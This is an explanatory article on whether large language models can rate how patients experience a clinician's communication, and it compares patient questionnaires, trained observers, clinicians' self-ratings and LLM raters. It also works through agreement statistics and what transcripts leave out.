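# Using language models to rate how patients experience a clinician's communication

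## What is being measured, and who can measure it

Health systems, medical schools and AI developers use large language models (LLMs), the AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to score how well a clinician communicated with a patient. The model, called an LLM rater in this role, usually works from a transcript of the consultation and gives a rating, for example from 1 to 5. Some institutions take these scores to show how the patient felt, for example whether they felt heard, respected or clearly informed. Patient-perceived communication quality is the patient's own judgement of these things. Any other rater, including the doctor or an LLM, can only estimate it.

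In an invented consultation, a woman of 58 comes back for the result of a chest scan. The doctor explains that the scan shows a small nodule, that most nodules of this size are harmless, and that a second scan in three months will show whether it is growing. The woman mentions that her sister's cancer began the same way. The doctor replies, "That must be frightening," then turns to the screen and books the second scan.

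After the consultation, the patient rates the doctor's understanding of her concerns as "fair", 2 out of 5, because she wanted to talk about her sister and felt that the chance had passed. The doctor remembers giving a clear explanation and making a kind remark, and would give 4. A trained observer, who has been taught to score recorded consultations with a set instrument, watches the video and gives 3, crediting the doctor for naming the patient's fear but marking him down for not exploring it. The LLM rater has only the words, which include a plain explanation, an expression of empathy and a definite plan, and it gives 5. All four may have done their job properly, but they had different evidence and partly different questions to answer. Researchers disagree about whose rating should be the standard.

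### The patient questionnaires

Patients are the best judges of many of a doctor's core qualities, as Picker Institute Europe argued in *What do you think of your doctor* (2006). Questionnaires are the usual way to collect their judgement, and three are widely used.

The Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems (CAHPS) is a family of surveys from a US federal body, the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). In the version for doctors' practices, AHRQ's *CAHPS Clinician and Group Survey 3.0 Measures* lists four communication items: explaining things understandably, listening carefully, showing respect for what the patient had to say, and spending enough time. RAND's *CAHPS Clinician & Group Survey 3.0* gives the full wording, which asks about the last six months in the form "how often did this provider listen carefully to you?" The four possible answers run from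 "never" to "always". *The Impact of an Adaptive mHealth Intervention* (Leng, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, 2025) describes the conventional scoring, which converts the answers to 25, 50, 75 and 100 and averages them over the items. A patient who gives the top answer twice, the second-highest once and the third-highest once scores 81.25.

The six-month window makes it harder to test an LLM rater, because the patient's answer blends several visits and the recording covers one. AHRQ has had visit-specific versions, but its *Evolution of the Clinician & Group Survey from Version 1.0 to 4.0* records that it issued none with version 3.0 because use of the earlier one was declining. AHRQ released a new visit survey in December 2020, still in beta. Some regional surveys also ask about a single visit. In *PES 2021 Adult Report Composites*, from the Massachusetts quality organisation MHQP, all four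 items take the form "During your most recent visit, did this provider...". Giving patients the form before they leave would tie their answers most closely to the recording, but AHRQ's *CAHPS Clinician & Group Survey* page advises against that, partly because ratings collected in the office may be more positive.

Patients use the Consultation and Relational Empathy (CARE) Measure to rate a single consultation. *The CARE Measure* (Mercer, 2004) lists ten items, each with a short explanation. "Really listening", for example, means paying close attention and not looking at the notes or computer while the patient talks. Other items include "Making you feel at ease", "Fully understanding your concerns" and "Making a plan of action with you". Each answer scores from 1 for "poor" to 5 for "excellent", so the total runs from 10 to 50. Scorers replace up to two blank or "not applicable" answers with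 the average of the rest, and exclude forms with more than two. The construct, or the quality the instrument is meant to measure, is a broad kind of empathy. In the Scottish School of Primary Care's definition, the clinician understands the patient's situation and feelings, communicates and checks that understanding, and then acts on it helpfully.

The third questionnaire, Gregory Makoul's Communication Assessment Tool (CAT), has fourteen items about the doctor and one about the team, all rated on the same scale from "poor" to "excellent". The items include "Let me talk without interruptions", "Talked in terms I could understand" and "Treated me with respect". *Translation and cultural adaptation of a romanian version* (Balanescu, Bojinca and colleagues, 2021) follows earlier users in counting only "excellent" as a pass, so even "very good" is a fail.

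That strict rule is a response to a common problem with patient ratings, the ceiling effect, in which answers bunch at the top of the scale and hide the differences between good and poor encounters. In AHRQ's *CAHPS Clinician & Group Survey Database 2019 Chartbook* (2019), which covers 330,390 patients, 85% reported that their providers "always" communicated well. Even with the pass rule, 89% to 99% of the 89 patients' answers to each CAT item in the Romanian study were "excellent", though doctors asked the questions in interviews, which may have encouraged politeness. Scores were lower among the patients with high blood pressure in *Impact of satisfaction with physician–patient communication on self-care and adherence*, where the share of "excellent" answers ranged from 28% for encouraging questions to 50% for letting the patient talk.

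Patients' answers to separate questions may also reflect one general impression. *Role of GP empathy on patient-reported outcomes in telephone consultations* (Sweeney, Ng and colleagues, 2026) analysed CARE forms from 1,023 patients in Scotland. A single underlying factor accounted for 87% of the variation in answers about telephone consultations and 84% for face-to-face ones. Patients who rated the listening highly nearly always rated the explaining and the compassion highly too. An LLM rater that scores the ten items separately may therefore be making distinctions that patients hardly make.

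### Behaviour and experience

The doctor in the example named the patient's fear, which is a behaviour that another person can confirm from a recording. Only the patient has direct access to her experience, including whether she felt understood.

Questionnaires mix items about observable behavior with items about the patient's own judgment. An observer could check "Let me talk without interruptions", at least roughly, while "Treated me with respect" depends on what this patient takes respect to be. One optional CAHPS item, about how often the provider used medical words the patient did not understand, falls in between, because a transcript contains the medical words but does not show which ones the patient understood.

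Trained observers mostly rate the clinician's behaviour. One scale in the Four Habits Coding Scheme, which Krupat and colleagues published in 2006 and the Ida Institute adapted for teaching, covers how the clinician handles the patient's questions. The lowest rating is for a clinician who does not invite questions or largely ignores them, the middle rating is for one who allows questions without encouraging them, and the highest is for one who openly asks for more questions and answers them in some detail. The CAT has a similar item, "Encouraged me to ask questions", but the patient decides what counts as encouragement.

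Someone other than the patient can also try to guess the patient's experience itself. In *Augmenting Interviewer Judgments of Patient Experience with Automatic Language Analysis*, Shi, Balazia and colleagues (2026) studied conversations between psychiatric patients and interviewers, who rated matching statements. The patient rated "After this conversation, I feel better." The interviewer, who had to infer how the patient felt, rated "I have the feeling that my conversation partner feels better after our conversation."

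In that role the interviewer is a proxy rater, someone who rates in place of the patient. So is a standardised patient, a person trained to play a patient and often to score the encounter. Fiscella (2007), in *Rating Physician Communication*, described standardised patients as a potentially more objective way to assess doctors, since they present the same case each time and can learn to rate reliably. They take part in the consultation, but their position differs greatly from a real patient's because they do not have the condition being discussed, such as a lung nodule.

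Researchers can ask an LLM to rate a clinician's behaviour ("Did the doctor acknowledge the patient's emotion?") or the patient's experience ("Did the patient feel understood?"). Both questions yield a score from 1 to 5, but the behaviour score is evidence about the patient's experience only to the extent that the behaviour and the experience are correlated.

### How an LLM rater works

Speech-recognition software first turns a recording into a transcript. A researcher then assembles the prompt, which is the text the model receives: the transcript, the items to score, a description of what each point on the scale means, and the required answer format. The model replies with a number for each item and, if the prompt requires one, a reason. Ordinary software extracts the numbers and combines them into a total.

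For the consultation above, the model might reply, "5: the doctor acknowledged the patient's fear and gave a clear plan." This reason is useful because a person can check it against the transcript. But the model generates both the number and the reason as text that fits what came before, so the reason may not accurately describe how the score arose. The choice of model and the wording of the prompt can both change the result.

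*Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (Hasan, Epstein and colleagues, 2026) describes a rater built on this plan for SOPHIE, a platform on which clinicians practise difficult conversations with an AI patient. The rater scores three skills: empowering the patient, being explicit and empathising. The team transcribed recordings from an earlier trial and gave each candidate model the transcript, along with the rubric and rating instructions that human raters had used. They compared ten model set-ups and chose OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on a low reasoning setting. They tested it against a reference rating, which averaged the ratings of standardised patients who had played the roles and four others who had watched the videos, and included none from patients under treatment.

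### Measuring agreement

Several statistics describe how well two raters agree, and they can give very different answers about the same scores. Suppose a patient and an LLM rater both score three consultations:

| Consultation | Patient | LLM rater |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 (poor) | 3 (good) |
| B | 2 (fair) | 4 (very good) |
| C | 3 (good) | 5 (excellent) |

Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, from −1 to 1. Pearson's r uses the scores themselves, and Spearman's ρ uses only their ranks. Here both equal 1 because the LLM rater's scores put the consultations in the same order as the patient's, with the same spacing. But each of the LLM rater's scores is two points higher than the patient's, so the mean absolute error, the average size of the gap, is 2. If a medical school set the pass mark at 3, all three consultations would pass on the LLM rater's scores,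 but only one would pass on the patient's.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how consistent raters are. Its absolute-agreement form also penalises differences in level. It divides the variance between consultations by the total variance, which includes the variance between raters and any leftover error:

ICC = 1 ÷ (1 + 2 + 0) = 0.33

The numerator, 1, is the variance between consultations. The 2 is the variance between the raters' averages, 2 and 4. There is no residual error because the gap between the raters is the same for every consultation. The consistency form of the ICC leaves out the variance between raters and gives 1, so a reported ICC is hard to interpret if the form isn't specified.

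Kappa compares how often two raters choose the same category with how often they would do so by chance. In *DischargeSim* (2025), a test of how AI systems explain hospital discharge instructions, a nurse and a physician each chose the better of two AI outputs and agreed 85.7% of the time. Chance alone would give about 50%, so their agreement was roughly 36 percentage points above chance out of a possible 50, a kappa of 0.715. Kappa between the LLM judge and the experts was 0.591.

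Weighted kappa extends this to ordered categories and penalises larger disagreements more. The three consultations in the table give 0.25 if the penalty is the square of the distance between the ratings, and 0 if it is the distance itself, so a weighted kappa is hard to interpret unless the researcher states the weights.

Published results have the same complications. In the SOPHIE study, the LLM rater's scores had a correlation of 0.759 with the human average and an absolute-agreement ICC of 0.746. The human rater with the highest correlation of any rater, 0.825, had an ICC of 0.744, while another human rater had a lower correlation, 0.806, but a higher ICC, 0.780. Hasan and colleagues had already rescaled each human rater's scores so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1, to remove personal leniency or severity. The same rescaling would turn both columns of the table into 0, 0.5 and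 1 and raise the ICC from 0.33 to 1, so an ICC calculated after rescaling is little guide to which raters were originally more generous.

Shi and colleagues found the opposite pattern in 106 interviews. On average, the interviewers' guesses were close to the patients' ratings (66.1 and 69.5 out of 100). But the correlation between them was only 0.365, so the interviewers were much worse at telling which conversations had gone well.

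Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that reflects real differences rather than measurement error. Researchers estimate it in several ways, each of which measures something different. Cronbach's alpha, the most common for questionnaires, measures how consistent the answers to a form's items are with one another. Sweeney and colleagues found it to be about 0.98 for the CARE Measure. A high alpha does not show that a doctor's average score would stay the same with different patients. A reliable score can also measure the wrong thing. For example, a program that rated consultations by counting the doctor's words would give the same consultation the same score on every run, but that score would not measure how the patient experienced the doctor's communication.

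### Why institutions want automated scores

Most patients don't answer surveys about their care. CMS's *HCAHPS Response Rate by Survey Mode* (2024) reports average response rates of 22% for American hospitals that surveyed patients only by post, 27% for telephone surveys and 32% for a mixture of methods. Sweeney and colleagues used a survey sent to 6,291 patients, of whom 17% replied. Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient experience in the new year* (2025) reports that paper response rates had been falling every year before the US government allowed electronic versions of the official hospital survey in 2025.

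Trained observers could fill the gap in principle, but the Scottish School of Primary Care notes that their work is so slow that few people use it outside research. Many clinics have begun to use ambient recording, in which software records the visit and drafts the doctor's notes. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 28% of doctors used AI to document billing codes, charts or visit notes, up from 21% in 2024, though that category is broader than ambient recording. A clinic that uses ambient recording may already have the transcript, and scoring every visit would then be a small extra step.

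Training is one of the three main uses institutions have for the scores. On the SOPHIE platform, 59 clinicians and students each held two practice conversations, and the average score from the LLM rater rose from 0.403 in the first to 0.471 in the second. There was no comparison group, so the rise could reflect familiarity with the platform as much as better communication.

Another use is judging working clinicians, where more is at stake. The purposes AHRQ lists for its survey include rewarding practices for high-quality care and helping consumers choose a doctor. An automated score that replaced the survey could affect pay and reputation in the same way.

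The third is judging medical AI that converses with patients. *Applications, Challenges, and Future Directions of Large Language Models* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 96 studies of LLMs in health communication. None from 2023 covered interactive uses such as health consultations, compared with six from 2024 and 32 from 2025. Evaluation methods varied widely. Developers can now simulate consultations faster than people can rate them. For *AIPatient Arena* (2026), an automated test of AI consultations, five medical experts reviewed each of 120 simulated conversations to check the scoring. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), psychiatrists played the patients and then rated the AI's communication. The LLM rater's agreement with these psychiatrists was 0.50, the same as that of a psychiatrist who evaluated the encounters.

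## Choosing whose judgement is the standard

In the invented consultation about the lung nodule, the patient gave the lowest of the four ratings, but in real consultations patients tend to give the highest. Researchers also find that people rating the same visits often disagree about which ones went well. An LLM rater that reproduces one person's ratings may therefore predict another's poorly, so its developer has to decide whose ratings it should reproduce.

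### Three ratings of the same visit

*The Evaluation of Physicians' Communication Skills From Multiple Perspectives* (Burt, Abel and colleagues, 2018) compared how patients, doctors and trained observers rated the doctor's communication in appointments with 45 family doctors at 13 English practices. Straight after each appointment, the patient and the doctor separately answered the same seven questions, including how well the doctor listened, explained tests and treatments, and took the patient's problems seriously. The questions came from England's national GP Patient Survey, and the researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 100. They obtained 503 complete pairs of ratings. For 55 of these appointments, four trained observers, all family doctors, watched the video and answered the same questions.

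The patients' mean score was 94.4, and 63.4% of them gave the maximum of 100. The doctors gave themselves a mean of 74.5, and gave themselves 100 for only 5.4% of appointments. The observers' mean was 57.3, which isn't strictly comparable with the other means because the team chose the 55 visits to include many that patients had rated poorly. Even so, the patients' median was 91 in the almost identical set of 56 visits that the team analysed in a companion paper.

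The study reports these correlations:

| Raters | Visits | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Patient and doctor | 503 | 0.009 |
| Patient and doctor | 55 | 0.015 |
| Doctor and trained observers | 55 | −0.006 |
| Patient and trained observers | 55 | 0.35 |

Only the last of these was statistically significant (P = 0.042). The doctors' ratings were practically useless as a guide to the patients' ratings. This was still true when the researchers compared appointments only within the same doctor, which removes the effect of some doctors rating themselves more harshly than others. The correlation may have been lower because most patients gave ratings at or near 100, which left little variation to match, and because some doctors may have filled in their forms in batches after several appointments.

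The observers' scores came closer to the patients' scores, but a correlation of 0.35 means the two sets share only about 12% of their variance (0.35 squared). The correlation would probably be even lower in ordinary appointments, because choosing visits with unusually low patient scores tends to raise it. The observers agreed better with each other, with correlations between pairs of observers ranging from 0.54 to 0.67.

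The companion paper, Burt, Abel and colleagues (2016), in *Rating Communication in GP Consultations*, used the same observers with a professional instrument, the Global Consultation Rating Scale. It covers twelve aspects of a consultation, such as gathering information and building the relationship. The correlation with the patients' scores was 0.29. Inconsistency among the observers explains little of this weak result. The variance between consultations was 1.01 and the variance between observers of the same consultation was 1.18, so the reliability of an average over four observers was

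1.01 ÷ (1.01 + 1.18 ÷ 4) = 0.77

For a single observer, the same formula gives 0.46. If the observers were perfectly consistent, the estimated correlation would still be only 0.33 (the observed correlation divided by the square root of 0.77). The remaining disagreement must come from noise in the patients' answers or from a real difference in what the two groups were judging.

Patients and observers mostly agreed about the good consultations. In the third of consultations that observers rated highest, 15 of 18 patients gave a score of 75 or more. But so did 8 of 19 patients in the third that observers rated lowest. An institution looking for poor communication will therefore get quite different lists from patients and observers.

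This limits what a test against observers can prove about patients. Suppose an LLM rater's scores have a correlation of 0.8 with the observers' scores, which in turn have a correlation of 0.35 with the patients'. The correlation between the LLM rater and the patients must then lie within

0.8 × 0.35 ± √((1 − 0.8²) × (1 − 0.35²)) = 0.28 ± 0.56

or between −0.28 and 0.84. It will be 0.28 if the LLM rater picks up nothing about the patients' views beyond what the observers picked up. It could be higher if the model notices something that matters to patients and that observers overlook, but only a test against patients can show that.

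### Evidence from other settings

Some studies have found no detectable link between observers' and patients' ratings. In *Does Communication Effectiveness Assessed by Communication Scholars Correlate with Patient Perception*, Ponce, Cordero and colleagues (2025) had three trained observers rate 108 video-recorded visits using the Communication Quality Analysis instrument. The patients rated the clinician's empathy and answered questions about their health anxiety, symptoms of depression and accommodation of pain, which is roughly how well they live with it. The observers' scores were acceptably reliable but did not predict the patients' ratings of empathy. None of the other factors measured predicted those ratings either, though accommodation of pain came closest, with a correlation of 0.17 (P = 0.08).

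The study repeated earlier work with a different instrument, to check whether the original instrument was the reason that work had found no correlation. It found none either, which makes that explanation less likely. However, with 108 visits a correlation has to reach about 0.19 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a weak one.

Clinicians' ratings of themselves are no better a guide to patients' experience in other specialties than in English general practice. In *Patients' and Clinicians' Perceptions of Clinician-Expressed Empathy in Advanced Cancer Consultations*, patients rated the clinician's empathy at 85 on average and clinicians rated their own at 62, and the correlation between the two ratings was 0.12. *Physicians' self-assessed empathy levels do not correlate with patients' assessments* reports no significant correlation between doctors' total self-assessment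 scores and their patients' perceptions, based on 945 patients and 51 doctors in radiology, surgery and other clinical specialties.

*Variance components of ratings of physician-patient communication* (Röttele, Schlett and colleagues, 2021) examined the sources of disagreement between doctors' and patients' ratings. In the study, 32 German family doctors and 252 of their patients with back pain rated shared decision making, open communication and overall satisfaction. Only 1% of the variation in scores came from doctors and patients alike rating some doctors higher than others across all three topics. Another 32.7% came from the two groups rating the topics differently, with doctors giving higher scores than patients for shared decision making and lower scores for open communication and satisfaction. A further 16.3% arose because the gap between doctor and patients varied from one doctor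 to the next, and 46.2% was unexplained. The study's design probably exaggerates the disagreement, because each patient rated one visit while each doctor gave a single overall rating for all the enrolled patients.

This may be partly because people mean different things by the same words. *What is clinical empathy?* compared definitions of empathy from doctors, cancer patients, students and members of the public, and found that doctors were notably more likely than patients to include the doctor's own emotional involvement. Salmon (2025), in *Clinical Communication*, calls defining good communication difficult and controversial, and traces many current ideas about communication "skills" to the ethical aim of helping doctors see the whole patient beyond the disease.

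Clinicians' observable behaviour is related to patients' ratings, though perhaps not in the way courses teach. *Which clinician responses to emotion* examined how clinicians reply when patients express feelings. Replies that left the patient room to say more were associated with about half the odds of a high rating (an odds ratio of 0.54), while replies that gave information or advice were associated with nearly twice the odds (1.91). Campos, Olivo and colleagues (2024), in *Physicians’ attention to patients’ communication cues can improve patient satisfaction with care*, likewise found that patients were more satisfied when doctors gave advice or suggestions. An observer who has learned to reward unhurried silence could rank such consultations in the opposite order from the patients. These studies are correlational, so the explanation may instead be that clinicians leave more room in conversations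 that are already going badly.

### The case for the patient

Only the patient knows whether she felt heard. If she says she did not, an observer who saw the doctor nod, summarise and ask questions has no grounds for correcting her. Supporters of patient surveys similarly argue, in AJMC's summary, that surveys measure parts of care that only patients can report, such as whether staff dealt effectively with their pain.

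A further, practical argument is that patients' perceptions predict what happens to them afterwards. The best-known evidence is Stewart, Brown and colleagues (2000), *The Impact of Patient-Centered Care on Outcomes*. The researchers audiotaped visits by 315 patients to 39 family doctors in and around London, Ontario. Trained coders scored each tape from 0 to 100 on how far the doctor explored the illness, understood the whole person and found common ground. Finding common ground meant that doctor and patient discussed and agreed on the problem and the plan. After the visit, the patients answered 14 questions about the same matters, and the team followed their health and medical care for two months.

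The patients' perceptions predicted several of the health outcomes and the three measures of medical care, while the coders' scores predicted none. Patients who saw the visit as patient-centred reported less discomfort and less concern about their symptom afterwards, and better mental health two months later. During those two months, 14.6% of them had diagnostic tests and about 8% had referrals, compared with 24.3% and 16% of patients with the least favourable perceptions. The difference in tests was larger for common ground alone. Of the patients who felt they had reached common ground with the clinician, 4.1% had tests, compared with 25.4% of those who felt they had not.

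The score coded from the tapes correlated only weakly (0.16) with patients' perception of common ground, and not significantly with the patients' total score. Stewart and colleagues suggested that doctors may learn to "go through the motions" of patient-centred interviewing without really listening. They also acknowledged that their coding method may have missed something important in the conversation.

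The study was observational, so it can't show that feeling heard made people better. Patients with milder problems may have both felt better about the visit and needed fewer tests, and the study adjusted for the type of problem but had no measure of its severity. Patients also reported both their perceptions and their own health, and a cheerful person may score well on both. That is less of a concern for the results on tests and referrals, which came from medical records that three doctors read without knowing the communication scores.

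The cancer study found a similar pattern. Patients' ratings of empathy predicted their anxiety after the consultation, how much their anxiety had changed since before it, and their satisfaction, while clinicians' ratings of their own empathy predicted none of these. But patients again reported their own anxiety and satisfaction.

### The case against taking survey scores as the truth

Critics raise several objections to patient surveys, most of them about the form itself. A patient may know how she felt and still give a misleading answer on it.

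The most obvious problem with patient ratings is the ceiling effect. In the English national survey, 94% of patients rate every question about the doctor's communication "good" or "very good", which is why Burt's team had to look for practices with low scores. A program that gave every consultation 94 out of 100 would therefore usually come close to the patient's score without reading any of the consultation. In defence of surveys, the ceiling hides differences among high scores but leaves low scores informative. Where patients gave low ratings, the observers usually did too, and Burt and colleagues concluded that a low average from patients is a reliable sign of poor performance, but a high one doesn't prove that performance is good. Averaging over many patients also reveals differences between doctors that single forms hide.

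Gratitude and dependence make the high scores still harder to interpret. Patients may want to stay on good terms with a doctor they will need again, or may make excuses for one who seems overworked. Burt, Newbould and colleagues (2017), in *Investigating the meaning of ‘good’ or ‘very good’ patient evaluations of care*, showed 50 patients the video of their own consultation, up to four weeks later, and asked about each answer on the rating form. One patient who had given a favourable rating said, "She wasn't very caring and she wasn't concerned about it at all." Two doctors who had not seen the forms then classified 230 of the patients' statements as positive, neutral or negative. When patients had ticked "very good", 84.6% of their statements were positive, compared with only 41.9% when they had ticked "good". Of the statements about "good" ratings, 18.9% were negative.

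This is strong evidence against taking "good" literally, but much weaker evidence for replacing the patient with another judge, because the researchers found the hidden criticism by asking the patients again, in private and at greater length. A developer who suspects patients are being polite can do the same for a sample of visits. The developer could also reasonably treat "good" as a lukewarm answer when comparing it with an LLM rater's score.

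A more fundamental problem is that two patients can receive the same care and rate it differently because they expected different things. Events outside the conversation may also affect the score. In *Physician Gender and Its Association With Patient Satisfaction and Visit Length*, a study of an American telemedicine service, the strongest predictor of satisfaction with the doctor was whether the patient received a prescription. In *Doctors’ engagements with patient experience surveys in primary and secondary care*, a family doctor complained that patients carry a bad experience at reception into the consulting room and then into their feedback.

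*Understanding negative feedback from South Asian patients* (Burt, Abel and colleagues, 2016) tested one version of this objection in an experiment in England. Pakistani patients give doctors lower scores than White British patients do in the national survey, possibly because they expect more or use the scale differently. In the experiment, 564 adults from each group each watched three of 16 acted consultations, half of which were scripted to show poor communication. The Pakistani viewers' scores were 11.0 points higher on a 100-point scale, after adjustment for age, health, deprivation and other differences. The gap was widest for the poor consultations and the oldest viewers, reaching 28 points among people aged 75 and over.

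Identical consultations can get quite different scores from different groups, as the critics say, but here the difference was in the opposite direction from the one that would support their argument. If Pakistani patients are more lenient and still give lower scores in the national survey, they are probably receiving worse communication, as Burt and colleagues concluded. An analyst who had adjusted the survey on the assumption that these patients were hard to please would have hidden the problem. The experiment was limited because viewers gave their ratings aloud to an interviewer, which may have encouraged politeness, and because all of them had to understand English well enough to follow the videos.

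Expectations are also part of the experience. The woman in the example wanted to talk about her sister, and another patient with the same scan might have wanted only the date of the next scan. Removing that difference from the scores would remove some of what they are supposed to measure. A prescription or a rude receptionist can also affect the scores, but neither is part of the clinician's communication. Asking specific questions about the conversation instead of overall satisfaction should reduce their influence, but won't remove it, because patients' answers to separate questions strongly reflect one general impression. UT Austin's *Studying Effects of Empathetic Healthcare* reports that David Ring, a surgeon who worked on the Communication Quality Analysis study, found in an earlier study that patients seemed to be rating almost the same thing when they rated satisfaction and empathy.

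Non-response is another problem. Of the patients eligible for the English recordings, 71.4% took part, a far higher rate than in most routine surveys. Those who declined often gave reasons connected with their medical problem, and the researchers had the impression that some of these problems were sensitive, so the recordings may include too few of the most delicate conversations. Missing patients distort the results only if their views differ from those of the patients who answer. Participants were broadly similar to other general-practice patients in age, sex, health and ethnicity, but we can infer little from this about embarrassment. An LLM rater would not solve this problem, because a patient who refuses to be recorded leaves no transcript, and when a recorded patient ignores the survey, nobody can check the model's score against her view.

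The remaining objection is that patients may judge doctors by their sex or ethnicity. The evidence on sex is mixed. *Physician Gender and Patient Perceptions of Interpersonal and Technical Skills* (Madanay, Bundorf and Ubel, 2025) analyses 345,053 online reviews of American doctors. Reviewers commented more often on women's interpersonal manner. In some specialties, women were more likely than men to lose stars for their manner or competence, or less likely to gain them. But people choose whether to write reviews, so these may not represent patients in general. In the telemedicine study, women were more likely than men to receive top scores. *(Dis)Incentivizing Patient Satisfaction Metrics*, which covered 190 doctors at one institution, reports no significant difference between men and women.

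The same institution did find differences by ethnicity. White doctors averaged 86.0% and Asian doctors 76.3%. Black and Hispanic doctors also had lower averages, but there were only five Black and three Hispanic doctors. Ratings may also depend on whether the doctor and patient are the same sex. In *Representation Matters*, a study of ear, nose and throat clinics, patients gave doctors of their own sex an average overall score of 97.8 and doctors of the other sex 95.0.

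Gaps like these do not prove that patients are biased, because the doctors may have communicated differently. *Emergency Physician Perspectives on the Use of Patient Experience Surveys* explains that researchers would have to show that patients rate doctors differently when the care is the same. Acted videos can provide that evidence, as the English experiment did for differences between groups of viewers. Where such bias exists, it is a good reason not to use raw patient scores to rank or pay doctors. The scores could still accurately record how patients felt, since a prejudiced patient may sincerely feel less respected by a doctor who treated her well. An LLM rater that closely matched those scores would also reproduce the prejudice.

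Finally, whoever writes a questionnaire decides in advance which parts of a visit count. *Made to Measure*, a paper on the ethics of measurement in healthcare, points out that survey questions cover particular features of care regardless of how much those features matter to patients. A patient may answer every item honestly and still have nowhere to record what mattered most. Interviews or an open question can help to find this out, again from the patient.

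### Matching the reference rating to the claim

The reference rating should come from the people whose judgement or experience the claim is about. A developer should therefore write down the claim before choosing the raters. For common claims, the choice looks like this:

| Claim | Suitable standard |
|---|---|
| These patients felt heard | The same patients' ratings of the same visits |
| The clinician used the skills that a course teaches | Several trained observers using the course's instrument |
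| Members of the public would approve of this consultation | Laypeople who watch or read it |
| The clinician can tell how patients experience their visits | The patients' ratings, compared with the clinician's own |
| Better communication scores predict better health | Later health outcomes, recorded separately |

Substituting one group's ratings for another's requires evidence that the two groups agree. Burt and colleagues note that people who rate someone else's care are commonly more critical than patients rating their own, so laypeople's ratings may not match patients'. Even if standardised patients agree closely with experts, that is not evidence that either group agrees with real patients. With a correlation of 0.35 between the patients' ratings and the observers', an average of the two describes neither group well. Reporting the LLM rater's agreement with each group separately is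 more informative.

The choice of standard also depends on the claim being made. Because patients, doctors and observers use the same scale so differently, Burt and colleagues advise treating patients' scores as relative. Enough patient ratings can support a claim that one doctor's patients had better experiences than another's, but they are a poor basis for saying that a doctor has met a professional standard. That judgement requires trained observers and a stated pass mark.

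In the consultation about the nodule, the LLM rater gave 5, the observer 3 and the patient 2. If a medical school uses the LLM's score to assess how well the doctor handled the patient's fear, the score is two points too high by the observer's standard. It is three points too high by the patient's own rating if a hospital uses it to report that she felt understood.

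## Checking what a recording can show

In the consultation about the nodule, the patient never voiced her disappointment that the conversation had moved on from her sister, so no model can find it in the transcript. Because a better model or prompt can't supply what is missing, a developer needs to check observability before building an LLM rater, meaning whether the recording or transcript contains enough information to recover what is being measured.

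### What a transcript leaves out

A transcript doesn't show whether a doctor said "That must be frightening" warmly or flatly. Most transcripts also omit pauses, so a reader can't tell whether the doctor waited for an answer. They don't show the doctor turning to the screen, or eye contact, facial expressions and touch. They also leave out everything that happened before the recording began, such as an hour in the waiting room or an earlier visit at which the doctor dismissed the patient's cough.

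Other sources could fill some of these gaps. Audio preserves tone and pauses, video preserves gaze and touch, and the appointment system may show how long the patient waited and when she visited before. But only the patient can report the thoughts she didn't voice, and recording the visit may lead her to leave more unsaid. The University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences* warns that patients may hesitate to mention drug use, domestic abuse or mental health problems when they know that AI will process the conversation.

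The warning comes from a September 2026 review in *BMJ Digital Health & AI* by Lucas Seuren, Robin Williams and Kathrin Cresswell. They studied AI scribes, the software behind ambient recording. According to Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026), they found that scribes miss gestures, facial expressions, movement and emotion, and that transcripts omit silences, which may show that a patient is hesitant or uncomfortable. Of the 27 articles reviewed, 13 were empirical, and the analysis of risks relies largely on editorials and opinion pieces. The review can't show how much these omissions change a communication score. The effect may be small when the standard is an expert's rating. In Hallmen and André's *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026), video and voice features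 improved the correlation with experts by only about 0.01.

The reviewers also found that the finished note omits much of what is in the transcript, including small talk and the patient's own story, values and concerns. A developer should therefore give an LLM rater the full transcript rather than the note, which summarizes what the scribe software treated as clinically important.

### A test with symptom questionnaires

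The most direct evidence on what a recording can show comes from Chen, Mau and colleagues (2026), in *Conversation as Measurement in Clinical Encounters*. They collected transcripts of 439 real visits, totalling 134 hours, from three ear, nose and throat specialists and one cancer radiotherapy specialist. They also had 273 questionnaires from 245 of the visits, which patients had usually completed shortly beforehand. Each questionnaire had ten items about voice, cough or swallowing problems, scored from 0 to 4.

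The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5 to divide each visit into phases, such as taking the history, examining the patient and recommending a plan, and to pick out the questions that the doctor and patient asked. They also asked it to fill in the patient's questionnaire from the transcript, and to leave an item blank if the transcript held no direct evidence for it.

If the model's answers differ from the patient's, either the transcript lacks the information or the model has misread it. To help tell which, one of the researchers spent 40 hours checking samples of the model's output by hand. GPT-5 had labelled 94.8% of 212 phases correctly, and 99 of 100 extracted questions were real questions from the transcript. The researcher also judged that the transcript supported all the model's decisions on 120 questionnaire items, including decisions to leave items blank.

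| Questionnaire | Items | Left blank | Weighted kappa on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | 1,660 | 65.7% | 0.488 |
| Cough | 480 | 67.1% | 0.527 |
| Swallowing | 590 | 52.0% | 0.539 |
| All | 2,730 | 63.0% | 0.508 |

The model left 63% of the items blank. On the roughly 1,000 it scored, its answers differed from the patients' by an average of one point on the five-point scale. Agreement was only moderate, as measured by a kappa that penalises the square of the distance between scores. The model also underestimated symptoms by 0.39 points on average. Patients may have played down their problems in conversation, or the model may have scored cautiously, but the study can't show which.

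Blanks were more common for some kinds of question. In the voice questionnaire, the model most often lacked evidence about social and emotional effects, such as feeling handicapped or left out of conversations. It had more evidence about practical problems, such as being hard to hear. In the swallowing questionnaire, it had less evidence about pain or the enjoyment of eating than about the effort of swallowing solids and liquids. Chen and colleagues treat this only as a tendency, since most of the cough items were often missing, whatever their type.

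The manual check makes it less likely that the model overlooked the evidence, but only one person did it. That person reviewed the model's answers instead of scoring the transcripts from scratch, which makes it easier to agree with the model. A vague remark might support either a 2 or a 3. The team had no corrected transcripts to compare with the software's, so some of the missing evidence may have been spoken but lost in transcription. Doctors who had read the questionnaires before the visit would have had less reason to ask about the same symptoms aloud.

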